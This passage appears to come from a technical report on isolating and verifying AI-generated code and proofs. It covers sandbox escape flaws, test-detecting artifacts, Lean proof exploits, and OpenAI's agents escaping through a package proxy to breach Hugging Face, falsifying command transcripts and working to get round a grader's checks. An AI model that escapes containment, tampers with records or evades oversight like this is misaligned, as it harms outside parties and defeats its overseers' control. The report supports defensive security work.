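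Daytona (2026), a sandbox provider, confirmed that code inside its sandboxes could reach the flaw before the repair. On shared machines, the code could affect cached files that other customers' sandboxes used. Daytona saw no escape to the host.

The proper fix was to update the operating-system kernel, but the exploit became public before many Linux distributions had an update ready. Docker first added a seccomp rule. Seccomp can examine the simple values in a system call but not data stored elsewhere in memory, and an older system call could reach the same flaw while storing the value Docker needed to check in that memory. Docker therefore blocked the older call completely, which cut off networking for many 32-bit programs. The next release restored the call and moved the check to AppArmor and SELinux, two security systems that can examine the request inside the kernel. On a machine without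 either of them, Docker could not block the exploit through the older call.

The software that starts containers also belongs to the trusted base. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) describes three flaws in runc, the program that Docker and many other tools use to start containers. An attacker could exploit them through unusual file-system settings, including settings in a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building a container image. AI systems often write Dockerfiles as part of a project, and a tester who builds an image from one lets the artifact configure part of its own sandbox.

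In its *GKE* security bulletins (2026), Google Cloud advises against relying on containers as a security boundary, because breakout flaws are very common. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.5 broke out of deliberately flawed containers in 49% of runs and that Claude Mythos Preview later saturated their benchmark.

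### gVisor

gVisor intercepts the artifact's system calls and handles them itself. If the artifact asks for its process number, for example, gVisor looks the number up in its own table and answers without contacting the host. It does need the host for some requests, such as reading a file stored there, but it makes its own system call and never passes on the artifact's. Its main component cannot normally open host files or create network connections directly.

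gVisor's developers conclude that an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host's operating-system kernel, which share no code. This separation matters most when a new Linux flaw appears. In May 2026, Google Cloud reported that two sets of container breakout flaws in Linux did not affect containers running under gVisor.

In 2021, OpenAI used gVisor to run model-written programs against unit tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that a malicious container could compromise its host because containers share the host's resources. OpenAI also added firewall rules that blocked all network connections except those the experiment needed.

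Intercepting system calls takes time. gVisor (2021) put the overhead at about 800 nanoseconds per call, compared with about 70 on ordinary Linux, so a test suite that made a million system calls would take about 0.7 seconds longer. Calculation does not slow down, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, though programs that do little work between system calls can slow down considerably. gVisor also has to reimplement every Linux feature it offers. If an honest patch needs a missing feature, its tests will fail, and the tester may wrongly blame the patch.

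gVisor cannot protect the steps that come before it starts. In June 2026, Google Cloud disclosed flaws in containerd, the software that prepares containers on its service. One could let instructions hidden in a container image run a command on the host, because containerd processed them before starting gVisor. The attacker needed permission to create containers, which an artifact inside a sandbox would not normally have. Google Cloud began releasing patched versions that month and advised customers to restrict that permission in the meantime. gVisor's own launcher has had a flaw too. Mondoo's *CVE 2025 2713* says that it started with administrator-like rights, which let ordinary users access restricted files.

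### Firecracker and small virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own operating system, so the artifact's system calls go to a kernel that nothing else uses. If the artifact takes control of that kernel, it still has to get past the program that runs the virtual machine and supplies its simulated disk and network card before it can control the host.

Amazon's Firecracker makes small virtual machines for running many customers' programs on one computer. OpenAI has also moved to small virtual machines. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a flaw in the jailer, a companion program that restricts Firecracker itself in case an artifact gets out of the virtual machine. The flaw could allow someone to overwrite files on the host.

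Firecracker had a flaw in the main boundary as well. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) explains that someone with administrator rights inside the virtual machine could make Firecracker write outside its intended memory. This could crash Firecracker or, under further conditions, let them run code on the host. The flaw affected an optional way of connecting simulated devices, so users could avoid it by switching back to the default. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fixed it. Anthropic reported the problem, and AWS said none of its services were affected.

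gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but they also argue that virtualisation alone does not make a system safer. Code that simulates a device can be more complicated than an ordinary system call, and it can contain exploitable bugs too. Neither method reliably prevents side-channel attacks, in which a program infers another program's data from effects such as the timing of a shared processor. The host needs its own protection against those.

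Even perfect isolation does not block access that the tester grants. If the sandbox has a cloud password and an open internet connection, the artifact can use both without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox.

### What SandboxEval tests

Rabin and colleagues designed SandboxEval to find such mistakes by testing the verification environment. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) contrasts SandboxEval with benchmarks that measure whether a model can break out of a container or will run dangerous code.

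The suite contains 51 short Python tests, each based on something that malicious code might try. The team ran them on Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems that lets people upload their own analysis code. Dyff ran the tests under gVisor as an ordinary user, with limits on time and resources. Its network rules blocked access to everything except a few internal addresses that the platform needed.

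| What the tests try to do | Number of tests | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about the system, its folders and its files | 19 | Much of this was accessible, including environment variables |
| Read or change files and their permissions | 17 | The code could write only in two standard system folders |
| Communicate with the outside, for example by web, email or cloud storage | 8 | All blocked |
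| Exhaust resources, gain administrator rights or damage the system | 7 | All recorded as blocked |

Environment variables are settings that a system passes to the programs it starts. Some of those on Dyff contained keys and internal network addresses, so the team reviewed whether the container needed them. This was probably the most useful finding, since artifacts can read environment variables without special rights. The tests also found 5,901 writable files, but these were less of a concern because they were all in `/tmp`, which holds temporary files, and `/proc`, which mainly describes the user's own running processes.

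On a researcher's laptop, by contrast, the tests could contact outside servers in several ways and shut the machine down. The comparison mostly shows that unprotected laptops are unsuitable for this work, and also confirms that those tests can succeed when nothing stops them.

### What a hand-written suite cannot show

Rabin and colleagues wanted to avoid damaging a misconfigured machine. They ran the information-gathering tests directly, but for file changes they only checked whether the code had permission to make them. For many of the riskier actions, they used milder substitutes. For example, they tested whether a program could write random data to a folder, since a program that can do so might be able to fill the disk. They acknowledge that these substitutes only indicate a risk, so some of the results in the table are inferences about what would have happened.

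The suite also recorded an action as denied whenever the test did not return the expected result. A missing library, or a cloud machine with no temperature sensor, could therefore be mistaken for protection. Testers should first run each test somewhere it ought to succeed, as the team did with some tests on the laptop.

The team also tried having three small Code Llama models write the tests. Only about 16% of the output was valid code, or 40% after the team removed explanatory text, and most of the valid tests still did not run properly. The final suite therefore covers the dangers the team thought of. It tests them one at a time, but an attacker can combine several harmless-looking permissions.

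None of the 51 tests exploits a bug in gVisor, a container or an operating-system kernel, so a Docker machine would probably have produced the same results before and after the Copy Fail repair. The tests also don't check whether an artifact can change its own verdict, so an environment could block every action they test and still fail to stop the nine-line SWE-bench patch.

### Code that recognises a test

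SandboxEval's actions are predictable, but an artifact can behave differently depending on where it runs. A sandbox may be easy to recognise. For example, when a program under gVisor reads the operating-system kernel's log, gVisor returns made-up start-up messages, including the joke "Committing treasure map to memory". A malicious program could check for those messages and do nothing harmful if it found them. It could also use the processor details and environment variables that SandboxEval collected on Dyff to recognise the sandbox.

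Volkswagen used this method to cheat on emissions tests. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in some of its diesel cars detected official tests from information such as steering-wheel position, speed and engine running time, and turned the emissions controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory's measurements were correct, and repeating them would have given the same passing result.

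Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Software testers can likewise vary the date, machine name, hardware and user files, and avoid folder names that reveal a test. They can also plant decoy passwords, which make the environment more realistic without exposing anything valuable, and watch for any attempt to use them.

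Testing code in varied environments makes bad behaviour more likely to show up but cannot rule it out, because the code may misbehave only when it finds a particular customer's name or receives a command from a server that the test network blocks. Giving the code real access would make the test more convincing but also more dangerous. It is often safer to keep the code in the same restricted environment after it passes. Code that behaved well only because it detected the test can then do much less harm, because it never reaches a machine with more access.

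### One in a million, a million times

The chance of an escape grows with the number of runs, just as the chance of a false pass grows with repeated attempts. Suppose each run independently has a one-in-a-million chance of an escape.

1. The chance that one run stays contained is 0.999999.
2. The chance that a million runs all stay contained is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 0.37.
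3. The chance of at least one escape is therefore about 1 − 0.37 = 0.63, or 63%.

If each run has a chance p of escape, the chance of at least one escape in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep the risk over a million runs below 1%, the chance per run would have to be about one in 100 million. A million runs is realistic, since OpenAI's review of cheating covered millions of training and evaluation attempts.

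Testing can hardly establish such low rates. If a million independent runs all stay contained, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of escape per run is below about three in a million. That bound applies to later use only if the tests resemble it, and they would not if the code recognises a test and behaves differently.

Real runs are rarely independent, which can put the chance of at least one escape above or below 63%. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the sandbox has a flaw that artifacts would exploit in one run in a thousand. Averaged over both possibilities, each run still has a one-in-a-million chance of escape, and the average number of escapes in a million runs is still one. But every run uses the same sandbox, so the chance of at least one escape in those million runs is only about 0.1%. If the flaw does exist, the tester should expect about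 1,000 escapes.

Suppose there are a million possible ways out, only one of them works, and an agent keeps notes so that each run tries a new one. Any single run still has a one-in-a-million chance, but a million runs will certainly find the way out. Training can have a similar effect without notes, because a reward for one escape makes the next more likely. The chance per run can also rise for everyone at once, as it did on unpatched machines when the Copy Fail exploit became public.

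Running every artifact in a fresh virtual machine does not remove a flaw that all the virtual machines share, or anything the model learned in training. A tester should stop all runs after the first confirmed escape, because every artifact still running may be able to exploit the same flaw.

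## OpenAI's cyber evaluation: a package proxy as the way out

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's evaluations reached the internet through the package proxy, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The proxy was an internal server that supplied software to every sandbox in the evaluation, so all of them shared this way out. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

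Two other accounts can be used to check that report. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from its own logs and from records that the agents had left on an outside server. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three researchers did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's safeguards or its repairs, so OpenAI is the main source for those.

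### Why the sandboxes had a package proxy

The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can attack a program through one specified vulnerability. Each task has a flag, a secret text that the agent submits to prove its attack worked. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. It also let some agents work far longer than its products allow.

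Each run had its own container with a command line and Python. Some tasks needed extra software, so containers could contact Artifactory, JFrog's package proxy, which OpenAI ran on its own network. OpenAI used the proxy for reliability and to keep containers from contacting public registries directly. Some research runs could also read websites through a second service, WebCache.

A package proxy works roughly as follows.

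1. Code in a sandbox asks the proxy for a package.
2. The proxy looks for it among the packages it has already stored.
3. If the package is missing, the proxy fetches it from a public registry and stores a copy.
4. The proxy sends the package to the sandbox.

The sandbox never contacts the internet itself, but in step 3 its request makes another machine do so. If code in the sandbox can choose any address for that step, the proxy gives it access to the whole internet. If the code can also add its own files to the store, other sandboxes can read them. The trusted base of an isolated sandbox therefore includes every service it can contact and everything those services can contact.

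### Missing files and a message board

OpenAI's agents first wrote a file of their own to the proxy on 20 April. On 8 May, a training task asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. The task was unintentionally impossible because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to make the proxy fetch the files and failed.

Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the proxy asking others to upload it. On 13 May, other agents found notes like this and started writing their own. They needed no exploit, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them store files.

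By 26 May, agents had used one another's notes to help find a flaw that let them reach the internet through the proxy. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

Agents also misused WebCache. On 13 May, one used a Hugging Face user's credential that was already exposed online to look for a missing file. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found signs that agents had also used two Hugging Face accounts that day to send unusually formatted files to the company's servers. Other researchers thought this looked like a search for weaknesses, but they found no evidence of a breach.

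### An alert, an outage and a restart

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the proxy. They created accounts there and installed add-ons that let them run their own commands. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to systematic probing inside its research network. Staff traced this to the ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the proxy to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

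The activity continued for another week, until the volume of traffic crashed the proxy late on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, found the unauthorised accounts and add-ons, and took the proxy offline on 5 July. Early on 6 July, it started a rebuilt proxy with an empty store. It also removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the functions that the agents had exploited, and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

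These repairs dealt with the route OpenAI had found, but the sandboxes could still contact the proxy, some of the proxy's functions worked without a login, and the proxy could still contact the internet. Agents reached an outside website just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the first new run that Wijk and colleagues studied.

### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

On 8 July, agents set up new message boards on the proxy. Many of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed, so the model may still have tended to use message boards after the proxy was emptied. However, according to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that started the main board had no information about any earlier one, and it seems to have come up with the idea independently.

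About 1,200 agents used that board, and they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Once one agent found a credential or a flaw, the others could use it, as with the shared notes in the earlier example of an agent that never tries the same exit twice. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained administrator rights in the virtual machine that hosted their containers. One then tried to contact the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through the proxy instead. Stronger isolation might have prevented the agents from gaining administrator rights, but it would not have closed the route through the proxy.

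Agents also took over a test application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open to the public. This gave them a machine outside OpenAI to work from. Modal says its own platform's isolation held.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents began uploading files that exploited Hugging Face's dataset service. They eventually ran code on 41 of the service's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part.

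A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think something probably stopped the runs from outside. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. It found that agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, CyberGym. It saw no tampering with public models or datasets.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own systems and set off another alert. While investigating that attack, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and it warned Hugging Face on 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that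 Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials, which is how OpenAI realised that the two incidents were connected.

### A false pass that needed no intrusion

OpenAI and Hugging Face describe the intrusion as an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. Their account is probably better than Hugging Face's, because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from recovered commands. But they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and they caught it making errors.

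Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit the calculated flags because they believed the grader would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they broke into Hugging Face to get round that check. OpenAI's grader did not check transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues say the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the calculated flags.

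This also casts doubt on ordinary ExploitGym passes. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to attack through the specified vulnerability. If that share applies to the tasks, roughly 270 to 360 of the 898 can't be solved as specified. Yet OpenAI found only 198 tasks that no model had ever answered correctly. Either the estimate is too high or models got some correct flags by another route, and a grader that compares only flags would count those as passes. Using a new random flag for each run would stop agents from calculating it, but someone would still have to check how they obtained it.

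Checking the transcripts might not have been enough either. In about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied, agents had falsified the record of at least one command. They had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the software that ran their commands, so the transcript could show one command while another ran. All the cases the investigators found were small tests.

OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders read. That is hard to reconcile with these false records, unless OpenAI means that the logs accurately recorded whatever the altered software reported. Both the log and the software that records the commands must therefore be kept where the agent cannot change them.

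### A dataset that ran code at Hugging Face

Hugging Face was also running untrusted input. Its dataset service opens user-uploaded files so that visitors can preview the contents. One of the agents' files made the service return private files from its own machine, including credentials, and another made it run commands.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described both entry routes as ways to run code. The company's later timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes the first route only as a way to read files, according to the summary quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's account agrees with the later version. The difference matters little to the outcome, because the files the agents read contained credentials for other systems.

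The software that opened the files could do more than read them as data, as with AgentBench's submitted answers. Hugging Face's machines also had access to much more than a preview requires. The agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after they first ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines.

Hugging Face closed the entry routes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. A safer way to preview strangers' files would be to open each one in a fresh sandbox with no credentials or network access, and accept only plain text back. A malicious file could then spoil its own preview but do little other damage.

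### Why one service defeated so many sandboxes

Artifactory was a large program with many functions the sandboxes did not need. It handled several kinds of packages, managed accounts and accepted add-ons. Willison (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes for a repaired version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. A read-only folder of approved packages would have offered far fewer functions to attack, though researchers would have had to decide in advance which packages each task needed.

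The proxy also kept files from one run to the next. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found secret key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator rights. Deleting each container after its run could not prevent this, because the files were on the proxy.

Tampering with a shared store can also make later verdicts wrong. Agents replaced a trusted container image in the store with their own version under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that any run used it. If a run had used it, the agent would have controlled the machine it was supposed to attack, and could have passed without finding the intended way in. Checking each image against a hash kept outside the proxy, as with pinned packages, would catch this kind of replacement.

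Unsolvable tasks gave agents a reason to look for another way to pass. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed. OpenAI found that agents given more time to reason were more likely to join the board, and agents with unsolvable tasks have no reason to stop early. A tool for reporting an impossible task might have helped, as it did in Gomez's experiment, though the tasks there were much simpler.

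OpenAI had several warnings, but nobody connected them in time. The staff who handled the June alert recognised the message board. When OpenAI rebuilt the proxy about a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They therefore dealt only with the damaged server, and OpenAI restarted the evaluation that had led agents to attack it.

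### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and required every run in this research environment to use a small virtual machine. The company denied all outbound network access at first and cut the sandboxes off from Artifactory, which it later removed from the environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the internal model.

Denying outbound access by default and removing the proxy address the route the agents took. The small virtual machines protect the host. OpenAI also plans to use two independent layers of network control, so that one failure does not give agents internet access, and to run regular automated attacks on its own defences.

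High-risk runs may still use a cached internet service if a task requires it, and other research runs may get live web access case by case. The trusted base therefore still includes a shared service. On 26 May, agents used WebCache to set up their own relay on Hugging Face's site, so a service that fetches live pages needs at least as much scrutiny as the old proxy.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That claim is made in hindsight, and staff did receive an alert on 27 June but let the run continue. The more useful change may be a new rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

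### The claim of a 100-fold reduction

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. It would therefore also help to make agents less likely to attack. OpenAI built a test of how often agents compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model uses the instructions and surrounding software of an OpenAI product.

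The result is preliminary, and OpenAI attributes it to ChatGPT in one passage and to Codex in another. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and its use of "can" leaves open how typical the reduction is. Agents in the original tasks had already been instructed to use only the specified vulnerability. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents understood the attack was out of scope and joined in anyway.

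Even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough for a large evaluation. If 1% of runs would attack an outside system, the tester should expect 200 attacks in 20,000 runs. Lowering the rate to 0.01% reduces the expected number to 2, but the chance of at least one attack is still about 86% if the runs are independent. The damage might fall by more than 100-fold, since each attacking agent would have fewer others to help it, but the network controls would still have to work.

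Better instructions are still an easy precaution. An instruction to stay within the test environment could leave the evaluation's tasks intact, whereas the product classifiers would have blocked them. Testers would have to check that the instruction did not also discourage agents from attempting the permitted attacks, because the models would then look less capable than they are.

### Finished artifacts and shared services

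Much of this could not happen with a finished artifact such as a sorting function, which cannot discover that its task is impossible, work on it for days or recruit other agents.

The agents were unusual too. OpenAI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and about 95% of those in the attack ran on an internal model trained to be persistent. They also had to find unknown flaws, whereas the agents in Anthropic's incident had an open connection. But about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, and one of those agents ran its own code at Hugging Face. The 5% share does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was less inclined to attack, because neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues say how many agents were running on each model in total.

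A finished artifact can still exploit a package proxy it can reach, for example through a dependency's install code. That code could then tamper with the software the proxy supplies for checking the next artifact.

A separate download machine avoids this for finished artifacts. An agent that has to choose packages as it works may still need a proxy. Giving each run its own proxy and deleting it afterwards would prevent runs from using the proxy to share files or pass them to later runs. However, a flaw in the proxy could still let the agent reach the internet.

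## Lean: proofs that contain programs

Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language, so a Lean proof can contain programs that run whenever someone checks it. Checking one can therefore be risky even though a proof, unlike a software package, doesn't have to be connected to anything. AI companies use Lean widely. According to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, slides by Lean's creator, every AI system that has achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad with formal proofs used Lean. The proofs can also be far too long to read. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) mentions a 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem, announced by Anthropic.

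### From source text to an accepted proof

Suppose an AI system returns a Lean file with a sorting function and a theorem that the function always sorts correctly. Lean works through the file one command at a time, each typically a definition or a theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes roughly these stages.

1. The parser turns the text of the command into a tree that shows its structure. A file can add its own notation, so an earlier line can change how Lean reads a later one.
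2. Lean expands abbreviations and translates the command into a much simpler core language, filling in details that the author left out.
3. When Lean reaches the proof, it runs the tactics. A tactic is a program that constructs part of a proof. One might split the sorting theorem into a case for the empty list and a case for longer lists, and another might search for a known theorem that settles a case.
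4. The tactics produce a proof term, which spells out the whole argument in the core language.
5. The proof kernel, a small program written in C++, checks that the term follows the rules of Lean's logic and proves the stated theorem. If so, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the collection of definitions and theorems that later commands can use.
6. At the end of the file, Lean saves the environment in a compiled file, which other Lean files can import.

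The proof kernel's check of the term does not depend on how the tactics found it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* therefore says that nobody needs to trust a tactic to trust the theorem. If a bug in a tactic produces a bad term, the proof kernel should reject the term.

### Why checking a proof can change files

Lean has to run a proof's tactics to produce the term that the kernel checks. The kernel doesn't open any of the user's files, but tactics are ordinary Lean programs that can read and write files and start other programs. Lean allows this partly so that tactics can call outside solvers. Tactics have the same permissions as the person who runs Lean, so one could copy that person's passwords and still produce a valid proof.

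A tactic could also tamper with Lean's verdict on a proof. In *A better Lean checker*, a discussion Rute (2025) started on the Lean community's forum, Niels Voss pointed out that a malicious file could alter the Lean installation so that it always accepted certain proofs. The file could even disguise the change as a repair.

A Lean file may contain initialisation code, which Lean runs when another file imports it, before processing the importing file's own commands. Editors process a file when someone opens it, so a reader may run the code just by trying to read the proof.

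Voss (2025) asked in *Can Lean REPL/LeanInteract be sandboxed?* how to contain these risks in a project that used a language model to turn users' requests into Lean code and then ran the code. One respondent recommended following the example of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, whose automated builds use a sandbox called landrun.

### Lean's ladder of checks

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or compromise the system. It counts unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. It describes four increasingly strict checks.

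| Check | What it adds | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Double check marks in the editor | The proof kernel has accepted a complete proof of this theorem, so an honest bug in a tactic does no harm | Honest imported files, sound axioms and a statement that means what it seems to mean |
| List of axioms | Reveals unproved assumptions anywhere in the argument | Honest imported files and a correct statement |
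| lean4checker | Puts the saved proofs through the proof kernel again, which catches theorems that a tactic added without a check | Well-formed compiled files, an uncompromised machine and a statement that nobody has altered |
| Comparator | Runs the proof's code in a sandbox and compares the theorem with a trusted statement | The sandbox, the trusted statement, Comparator's own code and Lean's logic |

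An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most Lean mathematics uses at most three standard axioms. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean records the gap as an additional axiom. If the sorting theorem relies on an earlier theorem whose proof is just `sorry`, the editor still shows check marks beside the sorting theorem, but the additional axiom appears in its axiom list.

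The manual is not entirely consistent about which check an AI-written proof needs. It describes Comparator as necessary only in high-risk cases, such as proof competitions with large rewards. The current edition adds "unaligned AI" to those cases. But the manual also tells readers to treat any unreviewed AI proof as malicious, and lean4checker assumes that a proof's authors are not "very cunningly malicious". Comparator is therefore the safer choice unless someone has reviewed the code.

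A model can get past the weaker checks without planning an attack. In 2025, Lean users discovered that an AI prover from DeepSeek had produced invalid proofs using an ordinary tactic. A bug in Lean kept the theorem out of the environment, and lean4checker could not catch this because it does not check whether the expected theorem is there. Rute suggested that a model could find such a bug by chance in training and then learn to exploit it.

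### Statements that have changed their meaning

A valid proof is no use if it proves the wrong statement. Lean lets users choose what symbols mean, which helps mathematicians who need specialised notation. In an example from Rute, a file redefines the plus sign for whole numbers to mean multiplication. Lean then accepts the theorem "1 + 0 = 0", because one times zero is zero. Neither the axiom list nor lean4checker flags a problem, and Lean still displays the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0".

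The redefinition could also be in an imported file that the reader never opens. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026) describes more drastic changes. A file can replace the code that processes the word `theorem`, or even the whole parser, so that the text on the screen no longer matches what Lean proves.

A theorem statement can be wrong even when no trick is involved. If the sorting theorem requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list, as GenProg's did, satisfies it, and the proof is valid.

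*Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) proposes putting the main theorem and the definitions it needs in a short file for a person to read, while software checks the rest. It also suggests testing important definitions with small theorems about them, much as programmers test functions.

The short file has to come from a trustworthy source. Henrik Böving, who develops Comparator at Lean FRO, the organisation that maintains Lean, warned that generating the file automatically from an AI system's output could easily introduce mistakes. Rute suggested that somebody could instead write the statement from scratch and use the AI system's work to prove that version.

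### Native evaluation: trusting the compiler

Lean can prove some statements by calculation, such as that a particular number is prime. Normally, the proof kernel does the calculation by following the definitions, which can be slow. With native evaluation, Lean compiles the calculation, runs it as machine code and accepts the result as an axiom. The proof kernel does not repeat the calculation, so trusting the proof also requires trusting the compiler.

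Programmers supply fast replacements for some functions. A proof uses a function's official definition, but native evaluation may run the replacement, which is supposed to give the same results. Voss estimated that Lean contains hundreds of these replacements and thought it very unlikely that all were correct.

In September 2026, Trail of Bits, a security company, reported a disagreement of this kind in a function that extracts part of a text. If the part started extremely far past the end of the text, the function's official definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that the same result was both empty and not empty. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the company used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

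The editor showed its check marks, but the axiom list included an extra axiom from native evaluation. Anyone who took the next step and read that list could have seen that the proof relied on the compiler. The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a partial fix about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining disagreement within five days.

Older versions of Lean used one general axiom for trusting the compiler. Since version 4.29.0, the main tactics that use native evaluation have added a separate axiom for each calculation, so a reader can see which results depend on each one. The manual describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside well-tested tactics, but lean4checker and Comparator cannot recheck it because they have no access to the compiler.

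The same problem arises when someone runs a program proved correct in Lean. The theorem is about the sorting function's definition, but a user runs the compiled version. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that applying the proof to the compiled code means trusting the compiler too. Voss said he would not rely on such proofs if the author might be hostile.

### How Comparator reaches a verdict

Comparator starts with two Lean files. The challenge is a trusted file that states the theorem and usually has `sorry` in place of the proof. The solution contains the same theorem with the AI system's proof. The user also lists the theorems to check and the axioms the proof may use. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, describes the following process.

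1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox. A separate program, lean4export, then writes the definitions and statements out as text.
2. It builds the solution in a sandbox, and this is when the AI system's tactics run. They can read the whole file system but write only to the project's build folder and to `/dev`, where Linux represents devices as files.
3. lean4export, again inside a sandbox, reads the compiled solution and writes it out as text.
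4. Comparator reads both texts and checks that the two theorem statements match, along with every definition on which they depend.
5. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It puts the exported solution through the proof kernel. The user can also have it checked by nanoda, an independently written proof kernel.

In the "1 + 0 = 0" example, step 4 would detect that the plus sign means addition in the challenge and multiplication in the solution. The DeepSeek proofs would also fail, because the theorem would be missing from the exported text.

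Exporting the compiled files to text protects Comparator from them. These files store objects as they appear in memory, including pointers, which are the memory addresses of other data. Lean follows the pointers without checking them, so a malicious file might corrupt any program that loads it. If a file took control of lean4export, it could still only send Comparator text, and any proof in that text would still have to pass the proof kernel's check. The two-process test of the sorting function relies on the same separation.

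In October 2025, Böving acknowledged that a solution might alter basic Lean definitions that the challenge never mentioned. Comparator now always compares the basic definitions that the proof kernel treats specially.

The extra safety makes checking slower. When Rute asked about speed in *FRO's new verifier* (2025), Böving reported that one recent proof took 20 seconds on a single processor core. At that rate, a million proofs would take about 230 days on one core, or just under six hours on 1,000. Other users wanted a faster mode for reinforcement learning, since expensive graphics processors sit idle while each group of proofs is checked. Böving refused because people would no longer know what it meant when someone claimed a proof had passed Comparator.

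Rute agreed that the official tool should remain strict, but warned that models would learn to exploit Lean's weaknesses if training had no fast and reasonably secure alternative. A sensible compromise is to train with a faster checker under another name and regularly run Comparator on a sample of the proofs it accepts. Developers would need to investigate any disagreement between the two checkers before the model learns to exploit its cause.

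### What a pass from Comparator assumes

Comparator guarantees that the solution proves the challenge's theorem with permitted axioms and that the proof kernel accepts it. The guarantee depends on six stated assumptions:

- The challenge's imports and the project's build files are trustworthy.
- Nobody has previously compiled the solution or any other potentially hostile file on the machine.
- The user has installed landrun and lean4export.
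- The sandbox works, and the solution does not exploit a bug to escape from it.
- The proof kernel is correct or, if nanoda also runs, at least one of the two is.
- The user does not run Comparator with administrator-like rights.

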